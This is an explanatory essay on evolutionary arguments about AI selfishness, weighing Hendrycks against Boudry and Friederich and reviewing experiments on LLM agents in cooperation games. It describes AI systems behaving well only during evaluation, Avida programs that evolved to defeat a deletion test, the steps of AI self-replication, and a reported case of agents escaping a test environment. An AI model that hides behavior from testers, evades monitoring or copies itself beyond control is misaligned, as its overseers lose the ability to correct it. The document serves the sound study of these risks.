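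The other change concerns the level at which selection acts. According to the summary, individual organisms can evolve to be altruistic, for example toward relatives, but selection among AI systems acts on information, where no similar mechanism exists. This does little to show that individual AI systems would be selfish, because information can count as selfish even when the individual carrying it is altruistic. In the appendix to the 2023 paper, Hendrycks counts a worker bee that dies stinging an intruder as altruistic as an individual but selfish on the level of information, because her surviving relatives carry much of the same information. By the same reasoning, an AI system that sacrificed itself to protect people would count as selfish if people responded by making more copies of its design.

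## Tame foxes, safer aircraft and self-copying programs

Whether a trait spreads can depend on who decides which of its bearers reproduce. A wild fox that lets people come close risks being shot by hunters or farmers. On an experimental farm in Siberia, the same behavior gave a fox the best chance of leaving descendants.

### The farm foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev set out to repeat the domestication of the dog with silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox that farmers raised for fur. He thought tameness, more than anything else, must have determined how well an animal adapted to life among people. According to *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999), he reasoned that behavior depends on hormones and brain chemistry, so breeding for tameness would change those systems and, through them, the animals' development. Lyudmila Trut ran the experiment with him and continued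 it for decades after his death.

According to Science News' *Fox experiment is replaying domestication in fast-forward*, the researchers tested about 100 foxes a year in a trial phase and bred from about a dozen that were slightly calmer than the rest. Trut then moved to a larger farm and bred from the calmest 10 percent of its foxes. *Human Social Evolution* gives about the same share for each later generation. The researchers first excluded fearful and aggressive animals, then selected for friendliness toward people once enough calm ones remained.

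By the fourth generation, a pup named Ember was wagging his tail. According to Undark's *How to Tame a Fox and Build a Dog*, about 2 percent of the pups in the sixth generation licked Trut's hand, rolled over for belly rubs and cried when people left, and 10 percent did in the seventh. The share of these "elite" foxes reached about 35 percent by the 20th generation and 70 percent or more by the 30th.

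To test whether pups inherited their friendliness or learned it from their mothers, Trut and Belyaev transplanted embryos between tame and aggressive females. The pups mostly took after their genetic mothers, Trut reports in Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. The institute also bred another line of foxes for aggression, and those foxes lunge at people who approach their cages. In both lines, the variants better suited to their environment left more descendants, but that environment included a breeder who wanted tame foxes in one case and aggressive ones in the other.

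Later criticism mostly concerns the foxes' bodies. Trut and Belyaev reported floppy ears, curly tails, patchy coats and shorter snouts, and many biologists concluded that breeding for tameness alone can produce a set of such traits, which they call the domestication syndrome. The geneticist Elinor Karlsson and her colleagues pointed out that the foxes came from stock that fur farmers had already bred in captivity for about 50 years. Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story* includes a 1922 photograph of a farmer on Prince Edward Island, Canada, holding an apparently tame silver fox. Karlsson argues that the supposedly new traits "were actually preexisting in the population." Trut disputed this, though she agreed that less than 10 percent of the farm foxes had not been very fearful or aggressive to begin with.

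Skull measurements partly support the critics. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* reports that tame and unselected farm foxes both differ more from wild foxes than from each other, although the samples were small. Karlsson's group also doubted that the domestication syndrome is as common as biologists had assumed. A response, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepts some of their points about the foxes but objects that they defined a domestication trait too narrowly.

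This casts little doubt on the change in behavior, but it helps explain why the change was so fast. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* attributes the rapid response of the first ten generations to genetic variation that the founding foxes already carried. Belyaev could breed for tameness quickly because some of his foxes were already a little tame and he could identify them.

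### Domestication and blind selection

The Lewontin conditions hold on the fox farm as they do in the wild. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich base their criticism of Hendrycks on cases like this. In *The Selfish Machine*, they accept that AI systems also meet these conditions, and so undergo natural selection in a minimal sense. But they think Hendrycks's forecast of selfish, power-seeking systems relies on blind selection, in which nobody foresees or chooses the result. Blind selection has produced many selfish animals, but breeders have also produced gentle ones, such as spaniels.

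Boudry and Friederich define domestication as human control over reproduction. Sheep are domesticated because people decide which ones breed. Cats are only partly domesticated, since most house cats choose their own mates, and animals that escape and breed on their own have gone feral. By this definition, today's AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models.

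A domesticated system can still be dangerous, as Boudry and Friederich say explicitly. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army might select AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich claim that the result depends on what the breeders want, and that nobody has shown that AI developers want selfish systems or will produce them by accident.

They also think AI development is a marginal case of natural selection. They borrow this idea from Godfrey-Smith, who in a 2009 book placed evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions. A population can be close to the standard biological case on one dimension and far from it on another. Empires, for instance, grow and compete without having offspring, and most computer viruses spread without mutating. The following table applies Godfrey-Smith's dimensions, and two that Boudry and Friederich emphasize, to AI:

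| Dimension | Standard case in biology | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of copying | High, with occasional random errors | Near-perfect copying of files, with most changes made on purpose |
| Reproductive specialization | Separate cells for reproduction, such as eggs and sperm | No clear equivalent |
| Smoothness of the fitness landscape | Small changes usually make small differences to success | Uncertain, since a new design can be a large leap |
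| Dependence of success on the variant's own features | High | Mixed, since price and marketing matter too |
| Lines of descent | Traits come from one or two parents | Developers borrow from rivals and from older models |
| Direction | Nobody plans the changes or picks the winners | People do much of both |

Most of these differences have little to do with selfishness. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" when developers share improvements across lineages. Such sharing makes a family tree harder to draw, but it can also help a harmful trait spread. Bacteria pass genes for antibiotic resistance to one another, which is one reason resistance spreads so fast.

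The last row matters most, as Boudry and Friederich recognize. Within it, they consider control over which variants reproduce more important than control over how variants arise. Belyaev's foxes support this view. Nobody designed their genetic differences, but he still got tame foxes by choosing the parents.

### When competition limits the breeder's choice

Hendrycks anticipated the objection in an appendix to his 2023 paper, where he explains why he doesn't separate artificial from natural selection. The people nominally in charge of an AI system often have little real choice, because they have to keep up with their rivals. Their selection is therefore "a function of competition, not a function of what improves safety the most". If one company breeds the selfishness out of its systems and they become less effective, another company can sell the more selfish kind. Once a society depends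 on a system, it may be too late to select against it, just as it is too late to switch off the internet and design a more secure one.

Dog shows illustrate his point. Breeders control every mating, and presumably none of them want dogs that struggle to breathe. But judges gave prizes to pugs with flat faces, and a breeder who insisted on longer snouts would have lost, so the breed ended up with serious breathing problems.

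So human control over reproduction doesn't guarantee a result that people would endorse. But we also can't predict the result from competition alone. Breeders of racing greyhounds compete at least as hard as pug breeders, and they get fast dogs. To predict what competition between AI companies will produce, Hendrycks needs to know what that competition rewards.

Boudry adds, in his summary of *The Selfish Machine*, that even governments in an arms race would have little use for AI systems that pursue their own ends. A government might want a robot that kills on command, but not one that turns on its operators. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone will select for disloyalty on purpose, but a government might still accept some risk of disloyalty to get a more capable weapon sooner.

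### Aircraft and reactors

Boudry and Friederich answer Hendrycks mainly with historical evidence. They argue that if competition forced companies to give up safety, dangerous technologies should have become more dangerous as more companies sold them, but aviation became safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide from 1968 to 1977, and one for every 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022, a roughly 39-fold drop in the risk per boarding.

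Airlines had commercial reasons to care about safety, because frightened passengers avoid flying. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988 revealed serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. But Boudry and Friederich also credit national and international regulation and a better understanding of physics and engineering, and the effects of these are hard to separate from the effect of the market. An airline can't gain an advantage by skipping inspections if every airline has to pass them. Such regulation changes which variants succeed, much as a breeder does.

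The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when that control weakens. Boeing was hurrying to match a new Airbus model and gave the plane software that could push its nose down because of one faulty sensor. American regulators had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing, and Boeing employees misled the regulators about the software. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Regulators then restored the pressure for safety by grounding the plane worldwide, but only after the crashes had made the failures obvious.

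Nuclear power is Boudry and Friederich's other example. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that nuclear power in Europe caused about 0.07 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, against about 25 for coal, mostly from air pollution. This shows that nuclear power is safe compared with coal, but not that competition made reactors safer. For the trend over time, Boudry and Friederich cite engineers' estimates of how often a reactor's core is likely to be damaged. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, puts this at about once in a million years for the best plants now running, whereas US regulators allow up to once in 10,000 years. The actual record is worse than either figure, with five major meltdowns at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima in about 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. Those reactors were older designs,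 which fits the claim that reactors have improved, but engineers' estimates also tend to leave out causes that nobody thought of.

Households seldom choose their electricity by comparing reactors, so consumer preference can't explain much of the improvement. Apart from the technology, Boudry himself gives most of the credit to public fear of radiation, which led to strict regulation. He thinks the rules have become too strict, because they make reactors so slow and expensive to build that people burn more fossil fuel instead.

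Both industries are good evidence against the claim that competition always erodes safety. They are weaker evidence about AI, because authorities regulated both heavily and because an air crash or a meltdown is hard to hide. Boudry and Friederich conclude that competition need not make a technology more dangerous, provided that consumer demand for safety, strict regulation and liability law determine what succeeds.

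They also point out two ways in which AI may be harder to regulate. The first is its breadth. A nuclear inspector can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, but a general AI system might help someone make a biological weapon, concentrate political power in a few hands or fail in a way nobody has anticipated. They answer that broad use will also bring many kinds of tests, and that none of this would favor selfishness in particular. That is reasonable, but many tests may still miss the behavior that matters.

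The other is opacity, since engineers understand airplanes and reactors much better than they understand neural networks. Boudry and Friederich reply that for thousands of years breeders selected for sweetness or docility without knowing about DNA. Sometimes it went wrong, as when a new variety of potato turned out to be poisonous. But selection by people who don't understand the mechanism is still not blind, because they can see the results.

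### Systems that hide from their breeders

Unlike a potato, an AI system might behave differently when someone tests it. Hendrycks argues that if a system already has some selfish traits and understands how people are evaluating it, selecting against selfish behavior may only teach it to behave well during the evaluation.

Boudry and Friederich agree that such a system would try to subvert its own domestication. But they object that a system can hide selfish motives only if it already has them, so the argument assumes the selfishness that natural selection was supposed to explain. They add that a properly Darwinian explanation would need systems to become a little more selfish in each of many generations without developers noticing and responding, and they have seen no good reason to expect that.

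The charge of circularity is fair if Hendrycks wants selection to explain where selfishness comes from. But selection never explains where the first variant comes from. Birds helped dark peppered moths spread, but they didn't produce the first one. Similarly, an accident of training could produce the first AI system that conceals something, and selection could then spread it. The moths also show that a single trait can spread by natural selection without building up gradually over many generations, although an organ as complex as the eye has to build up that way.

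The argument does need a reason for the concealing systems to spread, because hiding protects a system from its breeders without giving it an advantage over obedient ones. Suppose that out of 100 systems, 90 are obedient, 9 are openly disobedient and 1 is disobedient but hides it. A test removes the 9. The hidden system's share rises from 1 percent to about 1.1 percent and stays there however often people repeat the test, because the obedient systems pass too.

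Suppose that the hidden type also performs better when unobserved, perhaps by cutting corners, and so leaves 5 percent more copies. It will outnumber the obedient type after about 92 generations. If the test catches and removes 5 percent of the hidden systems in each generation, the advantage disappears, since 1.05 × 0.95 is slightly less than 1. An imperfect test may therefore be enough when cheating brings only a small benefit, but a large benefit requires a much better test.

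An experiment with digital organisms shows that concealment can also evolve where none existed before. Avida is a research platform in which short computer programs copy themselves, with random errors, and compete for space. Programs that solve certain logic problems get extra processing time, so they can copy themselves faster. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) reports that Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, tried to prevent his programs from evolving to copy faster. After each mutation, the system paused to measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

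Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. These programs looked dead in the test but copied quickly outside it. He changed the inputs to match those in the main environment, but rates still rose. Some programs now solved the problems only part of the time, at random, so a few got through the test by luck and copied faster afterward. He finally stopped the rise by tracking copying rates in the main population and deleting any program that was about to copy faster than its ancestors.

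These programs had no motives to hide and no awareness of being tested. Mutation produced some that happened to stop in response to the test inputs, and the test deleted their competitors. So concealment doesn't always presuppose selfishness, at least not in the harm sense. But the experiment depended on conditions that Boudry and Friederich would call feral, or close to it. The programs copied themselves, varied at random and went through very many generations, and Ofria controlled only one deletion rule.

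### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

Researchers have used evolution inside computers for decades, in two very different ways. In an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, a central program scores every candidate, picks the parents of the next generation and keeps the population at a fixed size. Self-replicating programs instead copy themselves whenever they can and sometimes die out, as *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) explains.

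The ecologist Thomas Ray built a well-known system of the second kind, Tierra, in 1990. He started it with one program, 80 instructions long, that only copied itself into free memory. The system introduced random errors and deleted old or faulty programs when memory filled up. Parasites only 45 instructions long soon evolved. They had lost their copying code and used a neighbor's instead. Hosts that resisted them evolved next, and programs that took processing time from the parasites evolved later. Ray had not rewarded any of this. Short programs are quicker to copy, and using a neighbor's copying code let the parasites be short.

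The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction in a 2026 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. According to the abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction in "breeder" scenarios, while in "ecosystem" scenarios selection arises from an open environment. The researchers warn that current research is moving toward ecosystem scenarios.

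Boudry responded in May 2026 with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, published in Quillette, and a fuller essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* He accepts the distinction, which closely matches his own between domesticated and feral systems, but doubts that AI is near the dangerous side of it. One of Müller's examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it and tests the new version. Boudry points out that people chose the tests, which are standard coding problems, so the agents that reproduce are the ones that do what people want.

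One reply Müller and his colleagues make to the comparison with domestication is that AI has many breeders. When a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can copy and modify the model, and thousands of users, hobbyists and competitors then shape which versions spread. They think this is closer to ecology than to farming. Boudry answers that medieval farmers also bred crops and dogs without central direction, and that breeders with different tastes produce many kinds of dog rather than one. He is right that having many selectors does not make selection blind. But diversity protects us only if the selectors want different things, because a harmful trait that thousands of them all reward can spread as widely as if one breeder had chosen it.

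They also say that people bred animals for traits such as fur color, which didn't make the animals harder to control, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence. Boudry's counterexample is the chess computer, which has become far stronger than any human player but no harder to control. However, chess programs only choose moves on a chessboard, and an agent that can write software and use the internet has more ways to get around its operators, whether or not it wants to.

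### If copying escapes control

Boudry and his opponents agree that programs copying themselves in the wild would pose a danger, because attempts to delete them would favor the ones that are hardest to delete, as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. Suppose there are a million such programs, and each makes two copies in every round before it shuts down. An evasive variant starts with 10 programs. A cleaning tool deletes 99 percent of ordinary copies but only 40 percent of evasive ones. In each round, the number of ordinary programs falls to 2 percent of what it was, while the number of evasive ones grows by 20 percent.

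| Round | Ordinary programs | Evasive programs |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 999,990 | 10 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 12 |
| 2 | 400 | 14 |
| 3 | 8 | 17 |

After three rounds the tool seems to have nearly succeeded, with about 25 programs left out of a million. But most of them are evasive, and because the tool deletes only 40 percent of evasive copies each round, there are a million programs again about 60 rounds later. If it deleted more than half of the evasive copies, their numbers would shrink too.

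Boudry expects an arms race in this situation rather than a catastrophe. Antivirus companies have fought self-copying software for decades without either side winning for good, and he notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But a fungus that infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians has probably helped drive about 90 species to extinction. He also expects well-behaved AI systems to help the defenders, which is plausible as long as those systems are at least as capable as the ones they are used against.

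The feral programs would also inherit traits from their ancestors. A reader who commented under Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails, because they descend from animals that people bred. LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2015), in *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, suggest that starting points matter in computers too. Among self-copying programs in Avida that had come together at random, they found that one class became better at copying itself while another was more likely to evolve new abilities. An escaped AI system that began as an obedient assistant might stay fairly obedient for a while, but its descendants would keep that trait only if losing it brought no advantage, or if selection had not yet had enough time to remove it.

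Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that self-replication is no longer hypothetical. They cite one report of AI systems that copied themselves without explicit instructions, and another of language models that broke into computers and installed copies there. They acknowledge that these abilities did not arise by evolution, but think the abilities could allow a move from the breeder scenario to the ecosystem one.

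The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, divides self-replication into smaller tasks. A system would have to acquire money and computing power, get its own weights, install them on another machine and keep the copy running. In results it published in 2025, leading models completed many of these tasks in controlled settings and did far better than models from two years earlier. They had more trouble with others, such as passing the identity checks that some service providers require and keeping a copy running for long. Completing the tasks separately doesn't show that a model could do all of them in sequence while people were trying to stop it.

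Even a system that can do all of this would not necessarily evolve, because selection requires differences between copies. Computers copy files so accurately that chance errors would seldom produce useful variation, but an agent might produce it by rewriting its own code or instructions.

In *What Does AI Want?*, his answer to the scientists' reply, Boudry argues that apparent deception in language models is imitation of human text and serves no interest of the model's own, since its future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone. One of his readers brought up a July 2026 incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that people can lose control of what AI systems do while still controlling which models get a successor. Boudry's argument about evolution could still be right,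 but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because a system can do damage without being feral.

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurements. They want risk assessments to examine whether the whole system around a model could evolve, as well as what the model can do. Such an assessment would have to establish who can start a new copy, whether copies differ in heritable ways, and whether anyone can reliably delete them.

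Hendrycks, Boudry and Müller all accept that blind selection among capable AI systems could be disastrous. They disagree about who or what decides which systems leave copies, which is an auxiliary premise rather than part of the principle of natural selection. At present people mostly decide, and what they select depends on what they can detect and what their customers, rivals and regulators reward.

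## Whether selection favors selfish language-model agents over cooperative ones

When AI agents trade, bargain or share resources, an agent's success depends partly on how the others treat it. Hendrycks warns that a population of altruists rarely lasts, because selfish individuals exploit them and leave more copies. Biologists have worked out the conditions under which this happens.

### When cooperation pays

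The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, yet two defectors do worse than two cooperators. If strangers play only once, and players with more points leave more copies, defectors will take over.

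Repeated meetings can change this. Suppose that cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 3, and that after each meeting there is a probability *w* that the same two will meet again. A reciprocator cooperates at the first meeting and then copies whatever the other player did last time, a strategy known as tit-for-tat. Two reciprocators gain 2 points each per meeting, and they meet 1/(1 − *w*) times on average. A constant defector gains 3 points from a reciprocator at their first meeting and nothing afterward. Reciprocators can therefore keep out a rare defector if

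$$\frac{2}{1-w} > 3, \quad\text{which means}\quad w > \frac{1}{3}$$

For any benefit *b* and cost *c*, the condition is *w* > *c*/*b*. Biologists call this mechanism direct reciprocity.

Keeping defectors out is easier than displacing them. A reciprocator loses a point to every defector it meets, so it needs enough other reciprocators to make up the loss:

| Chance of another meeting | Reciprocator's total with a reciprocator | Defector's total with a reciprocator | Share of reciprocators needed before they gain ground |
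|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 2.5 | 3 | They always lose ground |
| 50% | 4 | 3 | More than 50% |
| 90% | 20 | 3 | More than about 6% |

If one reciprocator defects by accident, its partner retaliates, and the two can then take turns punishing each other until another accident ends the cycle.

Players who never meet twice can still cooperate if they know each other's reputations. One simple strategy is to help only those who have helped others. According to *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), this strategy resists defectors if *qb* > *c*, where *q* is the chance of knowing the other player's record, *b* is the benefit to the player who is helped, and *c* is what the helper gives up. But players who help everyone do just as well while defectors are absent. If these unconditional helpers become common, nobody is left to punish defectors, who can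 then return.

Kinship is another route. Under Hamilton's rule, named after W. D. Hamilton, selection favors helping a relative if

$$rb > c$$

Here *b* and *c* are measured in offspring, and *r* is relatedness, which is ½ for full siblings and ⅛ for first cousins. If *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, selection favors helping a full sibling (1.5 > 1) but not a first cousin (0.375 < 1). Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene for helping, rather than how similar the two individuals are overall.

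With these payoffs, the threshold is one third for the chance of meeting again, the chance of knowing a reputation, and the degree of relatedness. These are mathematical results, like Fisher's sex-ratio argument, and whether a particular population meets their conditions is an empirical question. Nobody can learn from the formulas how often two companies' purchasing agents will deal with each other, or whether either agent will record what happened.

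### Cooperation between AIs and with people

Hendrycks argues that reciprocity, kinship and group selection will encourage AI systems to cooperate with one another but not with people. He thinks an AI system has reason to reciprocate with people only while they have something to offer it. Once AI systems are far more capable than we are, he expects them to gain as little from cooperating with us as we gain from cooperating with ravens.

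The formula supports the conditional part of this. If an AI system gives up 1 unit to help a person and the person can return only 0.8, *w* would have to exceed 1.25, which is impossible for a probability. But a gap in ability doesn't by itself make the benefit small. Beekeepers are far more capable than bees and still depend on them for honey. People now supply AI systems with chips and electricity and decide which systems to copy, so they can repay a helpful system by copying it more, which is what counts as success in selection. Hendrycks needs evidence that people will lose control of the chips, electricity and copying, or that AI systems will be able to take them without giving anything in return.

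Hendrycks misstates the condition for kin selection when he writes that it happens only when "the cost-benefit ratio is greater than relatedness". Hamilton's rule requires relatedness to be greater than *c*/*b*, so he has reversed the rule if he means *c*/*b*. In the example above, his version would rule out help between siblings, because ⅓ is less than ½, and allow it between strangers, because ⅓ is more than 0. Reading the ratio as *b*/*c* would still allow help between strangers, because 3 is also more than 0. His conclusion still holds, because if an AI system and a person have a relatedness of zero, *rb* is zero and can't exceed any positive cost.

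Group selection can favor altruism if groups whose members help each other outcompete other groups. Hendrycks argues that groups made up only of AI systems would outcompete groups that also included people, unless the people added value. He adds that selection between groups encourages hostility toward outsiders, as in chimpanzees, which help their own troop and attack others.

He is also too quick to assume that AI systems will cooperate with each other. Two copies of one model may count as close kin when they compete against other models, but agents from rival companies may not. Reciprocity between agents, as between people, requires repeated dealings or known reputations. Researchers have started to test this part of his argument by having language models play cooperation games over many generations.

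### Vallinder and Hughes's donor game

Vallinder and Hughes published an early experiment in December 2024, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Each population had 12 agents running on the same model. Every agent started with 10 units, and in each of 12 rounds, half of them could give units to a partner, who received twice the amount given. No two agents met more than once, so direct reciprocity was impossible, but donors could see what the recipient had last given and a little of what earlier donors in the chain had done. If every donor had always given everything, the agents would have finished with an average of 30,720 units.

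The six richest agents in each generation survived, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. Vallinder and Hughes ran this five times for each model, with 10 generations per run. On average, the Claude agents grew richer over the generations, the Gemini agents changed little, and the GPT-4o agents gave less and less. Vallinder and Hughes conclude that Claude "reliably" produces cooperative communities, but two of its five runs failed. First-generation agents gave an average of 44 and 47 percent of their units in those two runs, and 50 to 54 percent in the three that succeeded. That would fit a threshold like the one for reciprocators, although five runs are too few to establish it.

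The results also depended on the agents' information and options. When donors saw only one previous donation instead of up to three, cooperation grew less among the Claude agents and not at all among the Gemini agents. In another version, donors could spend units to destroy some of a recipient's. The Claude agents rarely did so and ended up richer, while the Gemini agents did so in 14 percent of encounters and ended up much poorer.

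Selection may not explain all of these changes. In the most successful Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, whereas in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. Some of the change may therefore belong in the Price equation's transmission term. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they didn't separate this effect from selection.

### Aggressive and cooperative strategies

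In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by fixing the strategies in advance. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 given above. Each model wrote 25 strategies of each kind with each of three prompt styles, and ChatGPT-4o turned them into code.

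Willis and colleagues then simulated populations of 12 agents. Every agent played 1,000 rounds against every other, drawing a new strategy of its kind for each match. After each tournament, they copied one agent, chosen with probability proportional to its points, and the copy replaced an agent picked at random. They repeated this process, a version of the Moran model, until only one kind of agent was left. They ran the simulation 100 times for each combination of model, prompt, starting mix and error rate.

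Without errors, aggressive agents took over in only 4 to 19 percent of the runs that started with equal numbers of each kind, compared with about a third expected if aggression had made no difference. The scores of the strategies ChatGPT-4o wrote with the simplest prompt show why. An aggressive agent outscored a cooperative one, averaging 2.09 points per round to its opponent's 1.55, but earned less than the 3 points that two cooperative agents each averaged when paired.

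Against an aggressive opponent, however, aggressive agents earned 1.81 points and cooperative agents earned 1.55. In a large population of only these two kinds, aggressive agents would therefore do better than cooperative ones once they made up more than about 78 percent of it. In the experiment, aggressive agents that started as two thirds of the population took over in 66 percent of runs, about what chance alone would produce.

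Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the experiment with four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. He reports 500 runs per condition, but his conclusion gives a total of 4,800 runs, which would be only 100 for each of his 48 conditions. The table shows the share of runs in which aggressive agents took over, with the range across models and prompts. In the rows with errors, each move had a 10 percent chance of being reversed.

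| Starting population | Expected by chance | Willis and colleagues, 2025 | Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal numbers, no errors | 33% | 4–19% | 2–27% |
| Equal numbers, with errors | 33% | 15–37% | 14–40% |
| Two thirds aggressive, no errors | 67% | 35–66% | 12–65% |
| Two thirds aggressive, with errors | 67% | 41–63% | 52–77% |

Selection never favored aggression in either study when there were no errors. It sometimes did with errors, perhaps because they make a deliberate defection harder to tell from an accident. In the last row, three of Zúñiga Bolívar's 12 combinations of model and prompt exceeded 67 percent, though he counts only two in his text.

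His figures suggest that the prompt matters at least as much as the company behind the model, which he concludes is the strongest correlate of the outcome. In error-free populations that started two thirds aggressive, aggressive Claude agents took over in 12 percent of runs with the simplest prompt and 59 percent when he had the model criticize and rewrite its own strategies. Under the simplest prompt, the four models differed by only 24 percentage points. Each company's model also turned its own strategies into code, so some differences between models may come from how they write code rather than from any tendency to cooperate.

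Both studies built in the main condition for reciprocity, which is a high enough chance that the same players will meet again. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, reciprocators can resist constant defectors if the chance of another round exceeds one half. In a match of 1,000 rounds, that chance is far above the threshold, and each player can remember what its opponent did.

### From groups of four to groups of 64

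In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied larger groups in which each agent could see how many others had cooperated in the last round but not which ones, so it could no longer punish a defector without also punishing the cooperators.

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini were asked to write strategies that were either "selfish" or "collective", meaning concerned with the group's welfare, for three games of 20 rounds each. In the public goods game, a player can keep 1 point or contribute it, and contributions are doubled and split equally among the group. In the collective risk game, a player has the same choice, but everyone gets 2 points if at least half the group contributes. In the common resource game, players harvest from a stock that grows back unless they take too much.

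The researchers simulated 512 users, each with an agent defined by its model and its attitude. After playing four games, each user compared results with another user picked at random and might copy that user's model and attitude. The chance of copying was 50 percent if the two had done equally well, and could rise to 73 percent if the other had done much better. A few users also switched at random. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, from 100 runs for each game and group size. Welfare runs from 0 percent for the worst possible total score to 100 percent for the best.

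| Game | Collective agents, groups of 4 | Collective agents, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

In the public goods game, the payoffs explain part of the difference. A player who contributes a point gets back half a point in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues also point to group selection. If half of all agents are collective, on average one in 16 random groups of four will consist only of collective agents, and its members will do well together. The chance of this in a group of 64 is less than one in a billion billion.

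The results for GPT-5.4 Mini depended heavily on the rules. In Zúñiga Bolívar's error-free prisoner's dilemma with equal starting numbers, it produced cooperative populations more often than the other three models. In the groups of 64, its selfish agents made up 65 percent of the population in the public goods game and 80 percent in the collective risk game. The studies measured different things, since the 2026 simulation also had different models competing with each other. Still, neither result supports calling the model cooperative or selfish in general.

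Willis and colleagues also did not use the developers' most capable models, and they had the models use little reasoning to save money. More reasoning might not make them more cooperative. *SODE* (2026), which tests agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, warns that models trained to follow instructions can be too easy to exploit and that reasoning models may give up cooperation for short-term gains.

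Changing the rules can have the opposite effect. *CoopEval* (2026) adds arrangements such as contracts to several social dilemmas, then increases the share of whichever models earn the most. Under these arrangements, cooperative outcomes reached 90 to 100 percent. In a public goods game with contracts, one model, Qwen-30B, ranked second when all models were equally common but second to last after selection had changed the mix of models. An agent's advantage therefore depends on which agents it competes against.

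### What the payoffs leave out

These experiments can test which strategies succeed against other agents under payoffs the researchers chose. They can't show how an agent will treat people, because no people take part. A "selfish" agent in these games withholds points from other programs, which is different from being selfish in the sense of harming people. Cooperation between agents isn't always good for us. Vallinder and Hughes point out that we wouldn't want different companies' agents to cooperate to fix prices.

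The experiments also do not show what real markets reward. The simulated users in the 2026 study by Willis and colleagues cared only about payoffs, had no brand loyalty, and could switch agents without expense or effort. Real users might drop an agent because it embarrassed them or exposed them to a lawsuit.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of payoffs can matter, although its experiment wasn't a cooperation game. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but with different instructions, solved the same arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Each agent began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. Another ignored errors but charged agents 1 unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, Claude created its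 replacement by rewriting the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents never learned the payment rules or their own results, so they couldn't have adjusted their behavior on purpose.

Over ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent when errors were costly, but fell from 37 to 10 percent when words were costly. The second market did not reward wrong answers, but agents that wrote less also made more mistakes, so selection for brevity also spread errors, much as selection for pumping blood also spread hearts that thump. At the initial average of 309 tokens per answer, an agent would go bankrupt in its fifth round, while at the final average of 160 it would last until its 17th.

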